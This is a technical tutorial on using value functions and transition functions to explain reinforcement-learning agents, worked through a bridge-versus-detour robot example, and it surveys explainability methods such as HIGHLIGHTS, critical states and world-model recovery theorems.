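# Value functions and state-transition functions as tools for explaining reinforcement-learning agents

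## What the two functions are and what each can answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer sets it to reflect what the agent should achieve. These agents play board games, control robots and recommend drug treatments, and the people who rely on them often want to know why an agent acted as it did.

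A value function estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. A state-transition function gives the probability of reaching each possible next situation after a given action. Both are standard in reinforcement learning, which uses them to work out good behaviour. A person can also store them and look up numbers in them to explain what the agent has learned. How well that works depends on what each function contains.

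### States, actions and transitions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions step by step when outcomes are uncertain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and uses it to choose an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. Many tasks break up into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state.

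The transition function P describes how the environment responds:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′, given that the present state is s and the agent takes action a

For each state-action pair, these probabilities add up to 1. The formula includes nothing that happened before the present state. This is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. In practice the state often leaves out some of this information, and any explanation based on P then lacks it too.

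A separate function, R(s, a, s′), gives the average reward on a step from s to s′ under action a. The textbook mostly combines P and R into one function that gives the joint probability of the next state and reward, and both can be derived from it. Keeping them separate is more useful for explanation, because P then describes only what happens, not whether it is desirable.

### Policies, returns and values

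A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities over actions, π(a | s). The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards carry.

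There are two value functions, and both are averages of this return:

V(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π

Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards

V is the state-value function and Q is the action-value function. Both depend on the policy, which is easy to forget when someone speaks of "the value" of a state. In a small example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid. Every move out of one special cell gives a reward of +10 and takes the agent to a place where it may well bump into the edge, and each bump gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the special cell's value is 8.8 if the agent moves at random, which is less than the immediate reward, and 24.4 if it follows the best policy.

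Values and transitions meet in the Bellman equation. The return splits into its first term and the rest: G = r₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return counted from the next step. Take the average of both sides for an agent that starts in s and takes action a. The environment sends it to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), the step pays R(s, a, s′) on average, and from s′ onwards the expected return is, by definition, V(s′). So

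Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

where Σₛ′ means a sum over all possible next states. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and putting that in gives the Bellman equation for V:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

A terminal state has value 0. In a process with finitely many states, there is one Bellman equation per state, and for a fixed policy and γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all. For an agent that always takes the best action, the equation uses the maximum over actions instead of the average.

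To explain an agent, it is more useful to read the equation as a breakdown of V than as a way of computing V, which is how most textbooks introduce it. The left side is one number, and the right side lists the outcomes that make it up, each with its probability and value.

### A bridge and a detour

A robot stands at a starting point S and has to reach a goal on the far side of a river. Going left takes it to a bridge, B. Going right takes it to a path with two stages, D1 and D2. After the first choice the only action is "forward". The bridge holds four times out of five, and otherwise the robot lands in the river. The whole task fits in a table:

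| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | B | 1 | 0 |
| S | right | D1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | forward | goal | 0.8 | +10 |
| B | forward | river | 0.2 | −10 |
| D1 | forward | D2 | 1 | 0 |
| D2 | forward | goal | 1 | +10 |

The goal and the river both end the episode, so both have value 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The Bellman equation is easiest to apply from the end backwards:

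V(B) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

V(D2) = 10

V(D1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(S, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Q(S, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

A robot that picks the action with the higher Q-value goes right. These Q-values are the same for every policy because S is the only place with a real choice. V(S), however, depends on the policy. It is 8.1 for a robot that always goes right and 6.75 for one that tosses a fair coin.

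The robot would have no reason to prefer the detour if the bridge's reliability, p, were at least 0.95. V(B) = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and Q(S, left) is 0.9 times that. At p = 0.95, V(B) is 9, the same as V(D1), so both actions are worth 8.1.

For a discount factor γ, the break-even reliability is (1 + γ)/2, so the choice of route depends on γ as well as on the bridge. At γ = 0.5 the break-even reliability drops to 0.75, and the same bridge, still failing one time in five, becomes the better route, at 3 against 2.5. The explanation "the bridge is too dangerous" mentions only the bridge, but it is true of this robot only because its discount factor is above 0.6.

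### Which question calls for which function

V measures how good the robot's position is. The bridge has a value of 6 and D1, the first stage of the detour, has a value of 9, so the robot is better placed at D1. V doesn't show which outcomes produce the 6, and a state that was certain to lead to a reward of 6 would have the same value. The size of a value also needs careful interpretation. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and changes no comparison between them (the proof is an exercise in Sutton and Barto). In a task with episodes, the same change can alter behaviour. A penalty of more than 10/3 per step would make the robot take the bridge, because the detour is one step longer.

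P gives the probability of each result of an action. Forward from B, for example, leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the river with probability 0.2. V leaves out these probabilities, but P alone doesn't show which result is preferable. If the rewards are swapped, so that the river gives +10 and the goal −10, V(B) falls from 6 to −6 while P stays the same. P also covers only a single step, and what happens over many steps depends on the policy too, since it determines the later actions.

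People most often want to know why the agent took one action and not another. Q ranks the actions, 8.1 against 5.4, and the agent needs only that ranking to choose. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with only V has to look one step ahead, which requires knowledge of the dynamics, whereas Q already stores the results of all such look-aheads. An agent with Q can therefore act well without any information about which states come next. This is convenient in a learning algorithm, but it makes the agent's choice harder to explain because people want to see the look-ahead.

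With P, R and V, one can redo the calculation as if the bridge were perfectly safe. Going left would then have a value of 9, which is 0.9 more than the detour because the detour takes an extra step. With the real bridge, going left has a value of only 5.4, so the risk of the river lowers it by 3.6. The detour is better by 2.7 because avoiding the risk gains 3.6 and the extra step loses 0.9. Neither 3.6 nor 0.9 appears in Q, and finding them required changing one entry of P and computing again.

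Some comparisons need less than this. If the bridge had collapsed completely, P alone would be enough of an explanation for anyone who already knows that the robot has to reach the goal. But when choosing an action means giving up one benefit for another, the explanation usually needs both functions and the rewards.

Even then, the answer is limited by what the state includes. Suppose the bridge always holds in dry weather and always fails in flood, and four days in five are dry. If the robot's state leaves out the weather, the table above and every number computed from it are still correct on average. If the state includes the weather, going left is worth 9 on dry days, which beats the detour, and −9 on flood days. "The bridge fails one time in five" accurately reports P but omits that the bridge fails only in floods, which is what a person would most like to know.

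### True functions and learned estimates

All the numbers so far are exact because the table lists every probability. A trained agent rarely has such a table and relies on estimates instead. Sutton and Barto use lowercase v and q for the true functions and capital V and Q for the agent's estimates. Many papers use capitals for both, so the reader has to work out which is meant.

The difference between the estimated and the true P can reverse an explanation. Suppose the robot tries the bridge ten times and uses the share of safe crossings as its estimate of p. If the bridge holds nine times, the estimate is 0.9, the estimated value of going left is 7.2, and the robot still takes the detour. If the bridge holds all ten times, which has a probability of about 11 per cent, the estimate is 1, the estimated value of going left is 9, and the robot heads for the bridge. It goes left because the bridge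 has never failed in its experience. That explanation uses the estimated P and is correct about the robot. The true P supports a different statement about the task, that going left was a mistake. A user deciding whether to trust the robot probably needs both statements, and should know which one is about the robot and which is about the task.

Estimates are also more accurate for some states than for others. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, too many for a table, so a program has to approximate. Sutton and Barto remark that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's expert-level backgammon program, may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, because games between strong players never reach them. This does little harm to the program's play. It matters more for explanation, because "why not the other move?" is about an action the agent seldom takes and so has the least experience with.

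The policy alone is enough to determine a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour. A model of the environment is optional, and some methods, such as evolutionary search, never estimate a value function. An analyst can still compute V and P for an agent that uses neither, and these functions would correctly describe the consequences of its behaviour even though they played no part in producing it. This matters for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produces the agent's behaviour.

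### What counts as an explanation

Here, an explanation is an answer to a person's question about what an agent does, built from these functions and put in terms the person can follow. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) present PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers the questions "Why take this action?", "Why not this other one?" and "When is this action taken?". They tried it on a taxi task, a box-stacking robot and a simulated choice of HIV drugs. The interface shows the expected future reward of states as an overview, but its answers come from a decision tree trained to imitate the policy, which shows the features of the state that lead to each action. For the taxi agent, they also estimated P by trying each action repeatedly in every state and counting the results, but they used this estimate to compute the policy.

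We can explain why an agent took an action either by identifying what in the present state led to it or by describing what the action should bring about. V, Q and P are mostly useful for the second kind of explanation.

The same division appears across the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. It includes, "by abuse of language", both methods that produce an explanation and methods that make the agent transparent by design. Explanations of single actions fall into two families. "Feature importance" (54 works) explains an action by the state that preceded it, and "expected outcomes" (31 works) explains it by what is expected to follow.

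This scheme has no separate category for value functions or transition functions. Work that splits the Q-value by type of reward falls under expected outcomes, as does work that reports the probability of reaching a goal. Methods that make the transition function itself readable, or that group states into a smaller process, fall under the explanation of whole policies. Displays of value such as PolicyExplainer count as visual analysis. Very few of the works Saulières lists use both functions as plainly as the bridge example does. One is a 2016 system by N. Wang and colleagues, which fills sentence templates from the agent's decision model. It uses the expected reward to justify an action and the transition function to describe how likely each outcome is.

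Of the 238 papers that Saulières's survey places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 tested their method in a user study, and the same number compared it with another explanation method. In most of this literature, researchers have assumed that a table of values or probabilities helps people understand an agent.

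## How the functions are obtained and stored

To explain a trained agent, an analyst needs its values and transition probabilities. Some agents already store them, but for others the analyst has to compute them from a record of what happened.

### Values from tables, networks and records

The simplest store is a Q-table, which holds one number for each state-action pair. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fills the table in from single steps. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry:

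Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the entry moves. The bracket holds the difference between the value estimated from this one step and the value now in the table. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot's entry for crossing the bridge has reached the correct value, 6. A safe crossing raises it to 6 + 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 6.4, and a fall lowers it to 6 + 0.1 × (−10 − 6) = 4.4. Four rises of 0.4 balance one drop of 1.6, so the entry keeps fluctuating around 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If an analyst reads 4.4 from the table, the low value may be due to a fall on the robot's last trip.

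This rule contains no transition probabilities. Each time the robot falls into the river, the update lowers the entry, so the frequency of falls affects Q, but the table doesn't store that frequency.

An entry may also be left over from the start of training. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained agents to play the video game Frogger and initialized every Q-value of two of them to 5,000 to encourage exploration. The reward for bringing a frog home was also 5,000. A high entry in such a table can therefore belong to an excellent move or to one the agent hardly ever tried, and only a count of the tries can show which.

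When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can compute the values from a description of the state. The deep Q-network computes Q this way. In an actor-critic method such as A3C, which Saulières describes as learning a policy and a value function jointly, the critic is a network that estimates V. A network returns a value for any state, including states the agent never visited, and training it on one state changes its output for others. This makes its errors harder to find than a table entry that was rarely or never updated.

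*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) estimates V without inspecting the agent's internals. The agent might be the product of reinforcement learning, evolution or hand-written rules. An outside observer records its states, actions and rewards in order and, for each step, adds up the rewards that followed, discounted by γ. The average of these sums over all visits to a state, or to a group of similar states, is the estimate of V.

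This method gives values only for what the agent does. An observer who watches the robot take the detour every day finds that V(S) is 8.1 and V(D1) is 9, but learns nothing about the bridge, and so can't use values to explain why the robot doesn't take it. The observer also has to choose γ, because the record doesn't include the discount factor that the robot's designers used. With γ = 0.5, the same record gives V(S) = 2.5.

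### Transitions from counts, networks and simulators

The usual estimate of a transition probability is a share of past cases:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

The probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′ is estimated by dividing the number of times it did so by the number of times the agent took a in s. Q-learning doesn't use these counts, so Sequeira and Gervasio added counters to an otherwise ordinary Q-learning agent, which requires one extra addition per step. If the agent never took a in s, both counts are 0 and there is no estimate. If it took a in s but never arrived in s′, the estimate is 0, although the transition may still be possible.

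A learned dynamics model is a network trained on recorded steps to predict what follows an action. Researchers often call it a world model, a term they use loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates models that work in observation space, such as camera images, from those that work in latent space, where the network predicts an internal code. A person can't read this code, so an explanation based on it needs another network to turn the code back into a picture or a description.

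To be useful in an explanation, a state-transition model also has to output the separate outcomes with their probabilities, or random samples of them. Suppose a network is instead trained to predict the robot's next position on the bridge by minimizing its average squared error. Its best prediction is the average outcome, a point four-fifths of the way from the river to the goal, where the robot never lands.

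A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state. If it can restart from any state, the analyst can place the robot on the bridge, send it forward a thousand times and count the outcomes, even if the trained robot always takes the detour. This is the easiest way to get evidence about actions that the agent avoids. However, the counts describe the simulated bridge, and the real one may be more dangerous.

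### What storage costs

In Frogger, the state that Sequeira and Gervasio defined has four features, one for each direction, and each feature has six possible values, such as "car" or "water". The agent has four moves. The sizes of the full tables follow:

| Function | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| V | 6⁴ | 1,296 |
| Q | 1,296 × 4 | 5,184 |
| P | 1,296 × 4 × 1,296 | 6,718,464 |

At eight bytes per number, Q takes about 41 kilobytes and P about 54 megabytes. A modern computer can hold both, but adding a fifth feature with six values would multiply the size of Q by 6 and that of P by 36, to almost 242 million entries.

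Most of those entries are zero, because only a few states can follow any given move. The agents' history covered 4,000 games of at most 300 steps each, or at most 1.2 million steps in total. Even if every step had been a new transition, at least 82 per cent of the table would have stayed empty. The bridge task has six states and three actions, so its full table has 108 cells, of which only six are above zero. Programs therefore keep sparse counts, storing an entry for a transition when it first happens and adding 1 each time it happens again.

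A network's size doesn't depend on the number of states, which makes it the only practical option for a game like backgammon. But if a network returns 0.8 for the bridge, the output doesn't show how many crossings that value is based on.

### Why the counts belong with the probabilities

Suppose one robot has crossed the bridge safely four times out of five, and a second robot has done so 40 times out of 50. Both estimate the bridge's reliability at 0.8. The detour is the better route only if the true reliability is below 0.95, and the second robot has stronger evidence that it is.

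The Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, makes the difference visible. At the 95 per cent level, it contains every reliability p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

| share − p | ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Take p = 0.95, which is 0.15 away from the observed 0.8. With five crossings, the right-hand side is 0.19, so 0.95 remains possible. With 50 crossings it is 0.06, and 0.95 is out of range. The end points of the interval come from solving for p, and 18p − 9 turns each of them into a value for going left:

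| Safe crossings | Estimate | 95% interval | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.38 to 0.96 | −2.2 to 8.3 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.8 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 3.1 to 7.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.72 to 1 | 4.0 to 9.0 |

After 50 crossings, the whole range for the bridge lies below the detour's value of 8.1, so "the bridge fails too often" is a well-supported explanation of why the detour is better. After five crossings, it is only a guess. The last row shows the robot from the previous section whose bridge had never failed. Its estimate is 1, but a bridge that fails one time in four could have produced the same experience.

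A stored probability of 0.8 can't be converted back into the counts it came from, so it can't be properly combined with new evidence. Averaging two probabilities from different weeks properly requires knowing how many observations each is based on. Stored counts can be added directly, so 4 of 5 and 40 of 50 become 44 of 55.

The intervals assume that the crossings are independent trials with one fixed reliability. If all 50 crossings took place during a single dry week, the interval is far too narrow to describe the whole year. With a full, dated log of steps, the analyst could notice this and count again with the weather included in the state, but the counts alone don't preserve the order of events. In a large table, some intervals will also miss the true probability by chance, about 260 of them if there is one interval for each of 5,184 state-action pairs.

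### Training data and test data

While learning, an agent tries actions that it will later avoid, so records from training and testing show different behaviour even on the same task.

Suppose a robot makes 100 training trips, tossing a fair coin at S to choose its direction. It goes each way 50 times and makes 40 safe crossings. It then makes 100 test trips and always goes right. Only the training record provides evidence about the bridge's reliability, since the test record contains no crossings. The test record is the right one to use for the trained robot's behaviour. In the pooled records, the robot goes left on a quarter of its trips, although it did so on half of the training trips and none of the test trips. The average return from S was 6.75 in training and 8.1 in testing, so the pooled average of 7.4 is not the value of the trained robot's policy.

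Sequeira and Gervasio let the user choose between data collected during training and data collected afterward. In their view, training data preserve the difficulties the agent met while learning, and data from after training represent the learned policy better. They computed their statistics over 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games together, but took the video clips they showed to people only from the test games so that viewers wouldn't mistake exploration for a weakness of the agent.

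If the state is complete, pooling is harmless for P, because the chance of s′ depends only on the state and action. In Frogger, the cars get faster at each level, but the agents' state includes neither the level nor the speed. An agent with a better policy reaches higher levels, where transitions involving faster cars are counted under the same states as those involving slower ones. The estimated transition probabilities can therefore change between training and testing even though the rules of the game don't.

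### Whose transition function is it?

An explanation that mentions a transition probability may refer to any of these:

- the environment's transition function, which determines what really happens
- the agent's own model, if it has one and uses it to choose actions
- an observer's record, which the agent never consults.

The transition function an agent learns can differ from one estimated from other data. For example, a robot that made ten crossings, all safe, estimated the probability of a safe crossing as 1, while an engineer's log of other crossings may give 0.8. If the robot plans with its own model, the engineer has to change the estimate in that model to change the robot's route.

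The counters that Sequeira and Gervasio added are an observer's record in this sense, even though they sit inside the agent's program and come from its own experience. One can check this by editing an entry. Overwriting the bridge's reliability in a planning robot's model may change the robot's route, but overwriting the same number in a Q-learning robot's counters does not, because that robot picks its route from Q. The counters can still support a good explanation of what an action leads to, but the agent does not compute with their probabilities.

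The Q-table and the transition counts can give different values. Right after a fall, for example, the Q-table may hold 4.4 for the bridge while the Bellman equation applied to the counts gives 6. An explanation that splits the agent's value into outcomes and probabilities should report this gap, because the agent acts on 4.4.

### What different agents store and use

The same check can be made for value functions, and agents differ a good deal:

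| Agent | Value function | Transition function | Basis of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q, in a table or network | none, unless someone adds counters | Q |
| Actor-critic | V, in the critic | none | the policy network alone |
| Planning with a learned model | often V or Q, to score the states where the look-ahead stops | a learned dynamics model | the model, with the value function if there is one |
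| Language model trained with a critic | V for partly written answers | none | the language model alone |
| Language model trained without a critic | none | none | the language model alone |

In an actor-critic agent, training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic estimated. After training, the policy network chooses actions without the critic, so the critic's values are evidence about how the policy developed but don't affect what it does next. Similarly, some agents with a learned dynamics model use it to generate practice steps for a policy network, then act from the policy network alone. An agent described as "model-based" therefore may not look ahead when it acts.

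For a language model that writes an answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the old text with the token added, with probability 1, so this step needs no stored transition function. The next state becomes uncertain when the model calls a tool or waits for a person's reply. Some training methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate the reward that a partly written answer will earn. Developers usually leave the critic out of the finished product. Methods without a critic, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generate several answers to one question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. That average estimates V for the question from observed returns, but no value function remains after training.

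### Reading transition probabilities from a policy

An agent that doesn't store a transition function may still have learned much of the information the function would contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must have learned this information if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. There is no reward function. The agent receives a goal made of ordered sub-goals, such as "eventually reach s and take action a, and be in s′ on the next step", and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Its policy is deterministic and may depend on the whole history. Finally, the agent has to be competent: for every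 goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability, and the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.8, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. This bound shrinks as the agent's failure rate falls or the goal depth increases.

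The proof shows how to get the estimate. It requires that nothing end the episode, so the bridge task must be changed, for example by letting the robot return to S after each crossing or fall. The analyst then gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can go left first and then make at most k safe crossings in ten attempts, or go right first and then make more than k. The first move serves only to reveal which alternative the robot is pursuing.

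With k = 7, "more than seven" has a probability of 0.68, so a competent robot starts by going right. With k = 8, "at most eight" has a probability of 0.62, so the robot starts by going left. The switch at 8 gives an estimate of (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. With 50 attempts, the best robot switches at 40 and the estimate is 0.79. The analyst needs only the robot's first move for each value of k, so nobody has to cross the bridge.

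The original choice between bridge and detour is a single question of this kind. If the robot maximises its return with γ = 0.9 and goes right, we can conclude only that the bridge's reliability is at most 0.95. The method of Richens and colleagues works because it moves the break-even point step by step until the robot's choice changes. It also works when the agent is fairly incompetent. At a failure rate of 0.5, the robot in the ten-crossing version could switch at 8 or at 9, so the estimate would be 0.75 or 0.85.

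The experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the repetitions to 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited experience. The average error was low even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition.

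These agents, however, planned with a learned model. The experiment is a fair test of the recovery method, which had access only to their policies. But it is not evidence that an agent trained without a model acquires one, and the argument for that claim rests on the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent whose goals must all come true on the next step can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, even if it doesn't know how likely. For example, if two bridges are equally reliable, either choice is optimal whether they hold nine times in ten or one time in ten. No procedure can therefore recover even a rough range for the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

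The theorem shows that a policy encodes a transition function, not that the agent uses it to plan. The paper states this limit, which is the most important one for explanation. The recovered probabilities also approximate those of the real environment, because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds there. If we assume instead that the agent acts competently according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Anyone who wants to explain an agent's mistake needs this second assumption and has to justify it.

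The original proof covers only deterministic agents that observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose at random and whose failure rate is below one half, and to partially observed environments. Randomness makes the guaranteed estimate less precise, but a capable agent must still learn the transitions.

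It is more doubtful that real agents meet the competence condition. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose policy depends only on the present state and the goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed level below 1 as goals get deeper. They propose guarantees for single transitions instead. For example, an agent that succeeds on goals involving the bridge must have the bridge's reliability nearly right, whatever it has learned about the rest of the map. With n = 50, a failure rate of 0.05 and a true reliability of 0.8, their bound on the error is about 0.02. But their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't discover the transition function of an unknown one.

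All of these methods also need an agent that accepts new goals in the required form. The bridge robot doesn't, because it was trained for one task with one reward function. For agents like it, the practical sources are still a record of steps or a simulator.

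## Using values to find the decisions that matter

Many trained agents store a value function but no transition function, so attempts to explain them have often started from values alone. Values can show when an agent's prospects changed and in which states its choice of action makes a large difference. A person can then watch a few important moments instead of hours of ordinary behaviour.

### Value over the course of an episode

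The simplest display is a graph of the agent's value estimate at each step. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave an early example in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained deep Q-networks to play seven Atari video games from the screen images. In one of these games, Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots enemies. Over 30 frames, the network's predicted value jumped after an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its starting level once the enemy was gone.

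The jump suggests that the network treats this enemy as a chance to score rather than as a threat. The fall at the end is easier to misread because it follows a success. Value counts only future reward, so points drop out of the estimate as soon as the agent has them. The bridge robot's values on the detour are 8.1, 9 and 10, and then 0 at the goal. The value rises from 9 to 10 because the reward is one step closer and so less discounted. The rise doesn't reflect a good decision, since D1 offers no choice. A robot that always goes left has values of 5.4, 6 and 0, and the 0 is the same whether it reaches the goal or falls into the river. The graph needs to show the rewards beside the values to distinguish these two outcomes.

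Such a graph also shows only that the enemy and the jump in value coincided. The network computes its estimate from the last four frames, so one could test whether the enemy caused the jump by erasing the enemy from those frames and computing the value again.

Value estimates can also suggest what an agent hasn't learned, when they stay flat where someone who knows the game's rules would expect them to rise. *Graying the black box* (2016) examined a Seaquest network that scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. Its value estimates didn't rise when a diver was available or already on board, and in one case the agent shot at a diver as if it were an enemy.

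The graph's scale depends on the rewards used in training, which may differ from the game's own scoring. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. A network trained this way can't learn that a 50-point diver is worth more than a 20-point enemy, and its values don't convert into points.

### How much the choice changes

A graph of V shows when prospects changed but not whether the agent could have done anything about it. For that we need the Q-values of the different actions in one state. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the action gap between the best and the worst action:

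I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

They took the measure from earlier work on teaching, where one agent used it to decide when advice to another was worth giving.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a) over all actions) > t

where the analyst chooses the threshold t. The left side is what the agent would lose, on average, by picking one action at random. A third version subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a method for comparing two agents by showing where they would act differently, uses this version for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline and credits it to Huber and colleagues.

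At S, the robot's Q-values are 8.1 and 5.4. With only two actions, the measures can't disagree about much: the first and third are both 2.7, and the second is half of that. They come apart when S has a third action:

| Actions at S | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 2.7 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| left, right, jump into the river (−10) | 18.1 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
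| left, right, a second detour just as good (8.1) | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

Adding the option of jumping into the river makes S look almost seven times as important by the first measure, although no sensible robot would jump. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and expect it to be worst when there are many actions. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a second detour leaves the best-minus-worst gap at 2.7 even though two of the three actions are now equally good. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) criticizes the classic measure for this reason, since a state with several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is clearly superior. Its modified measure also includes closeness to the goal, which it can estimate with V, rescaled using its lowest and highest values. V is an unreliable substitute for closeness in the bridge task, where B is one step from the goal with a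 value of 6 and D1 is two steps away with a value of 9.

Which alternative to compare with the agent's chosen action depends on the purpose of the explanation. The second-best action is the one to use for learning why the agent preferred its choice to the nearest alternative. Someone supervising a robot that may malfunction has more reason to consider the worst action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines importance separately for each environment because the available actions differ.

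When a controller's actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the worst action may be absurd and the second-best nearly identical to the best. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) therefore limits the size of the mistake. It covers controllers that learned by imitating an expert and so have no Q-values of their own. The method freezes the controller and trains a critic alongside an adversary, a second policy that changes each action by at most a fixed amount. It then scores each state in the expert's demonstrations by a difference in Q around the expert's action, which compares that action with a small mistake the controller might really make.

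### Reading importance from the policy instead

Huang and colleagues offer a second definition for agents without Q-values to inspect, in which a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is low. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions, and it is zero when the agent always takes the same action in that state.

This works only with the right kind of training, because an ordinary agent ends up nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained theirs with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still earning a high return. The agent then acts less randomly in states where the choice matters more. For the bridge robot, the best policy under this training goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.7/α)), where α is the weight on randomness (not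 the learning rate of the previous section). This is 94 per cent at α = 1 and 57 per cent at α = 10. The action gap is 2.7 in both cases, but under a fixed entropy threshold S could count as critical at α = 1 and not at α = 10. Huang and colleagues also found Q-values more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without making its behaviour more varied.

*CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, relies on the reverse pattern. In its experiments, highly critical states had clearly higher entropy than the rest. The proposed explanation is that these are hard decisions where several actions look plausible. The two patterns are compatible because the meaning of entropy depends on training. An agent rewarded for randomness acts randomly where doing so loses little other reward, so low entropy marks the important states. Without that incentive,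 high entropy may mean that the agent hasn't learned which action is best. An analyst therefore needs to know how an agent was trained to interpret its entropy.

### A dangerous state with no gap

At B, on the bridge, the robot has only one action, "forward", so the best action is also the worst and every version of the action gap is zero. Yet B is the most dangerous place in the task, and the robot falls there one time in five. The action gap measures how much the choice of action matters, not how dangerous the state is.

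Suppose the robot can also turn back from B to S, losing only time. Turning back is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.3, more than the 6 for going forward, so B now has a gap of 1.3. The value of going left from S rises to 0.9 × 7.3 = 6.6, and the gap at S shrinks from 2.7 to 1.5. The bridge is as unreliable as before, but the decision at S matters less because the robot can now undo the mistake.

Gaps also shrink with distance from the reward. If both routes were nine steps longer, discounting would reduce the gap at S to about 1.0, even though the bridge and its consequences would be the same. Measuring importance by the gap therefore tends to favour late, obvious decisions over early ones. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the best-minus-worst measure on a small version of Pac-Man. In the scenarios where Pac-Man had to eat, the states it identified as important were those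 with food directly beside him, where a player needs little guidance.

Finally, Q(s, a) assumes that the agent departs from its policy once and then returns to it. A run of mistakes may lose far more reward than one would expect from the separate gaps. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the loss directly. It replaces the agent's next n actions with random ones in a simulator, records how much reward the agent loses, and repeats this until the estimate of the average loss is precise enough. For the original robot at S, with n = 1, the average loss is 8.1 − 6.75 = 1.35, the same as the best-minus-average gap.

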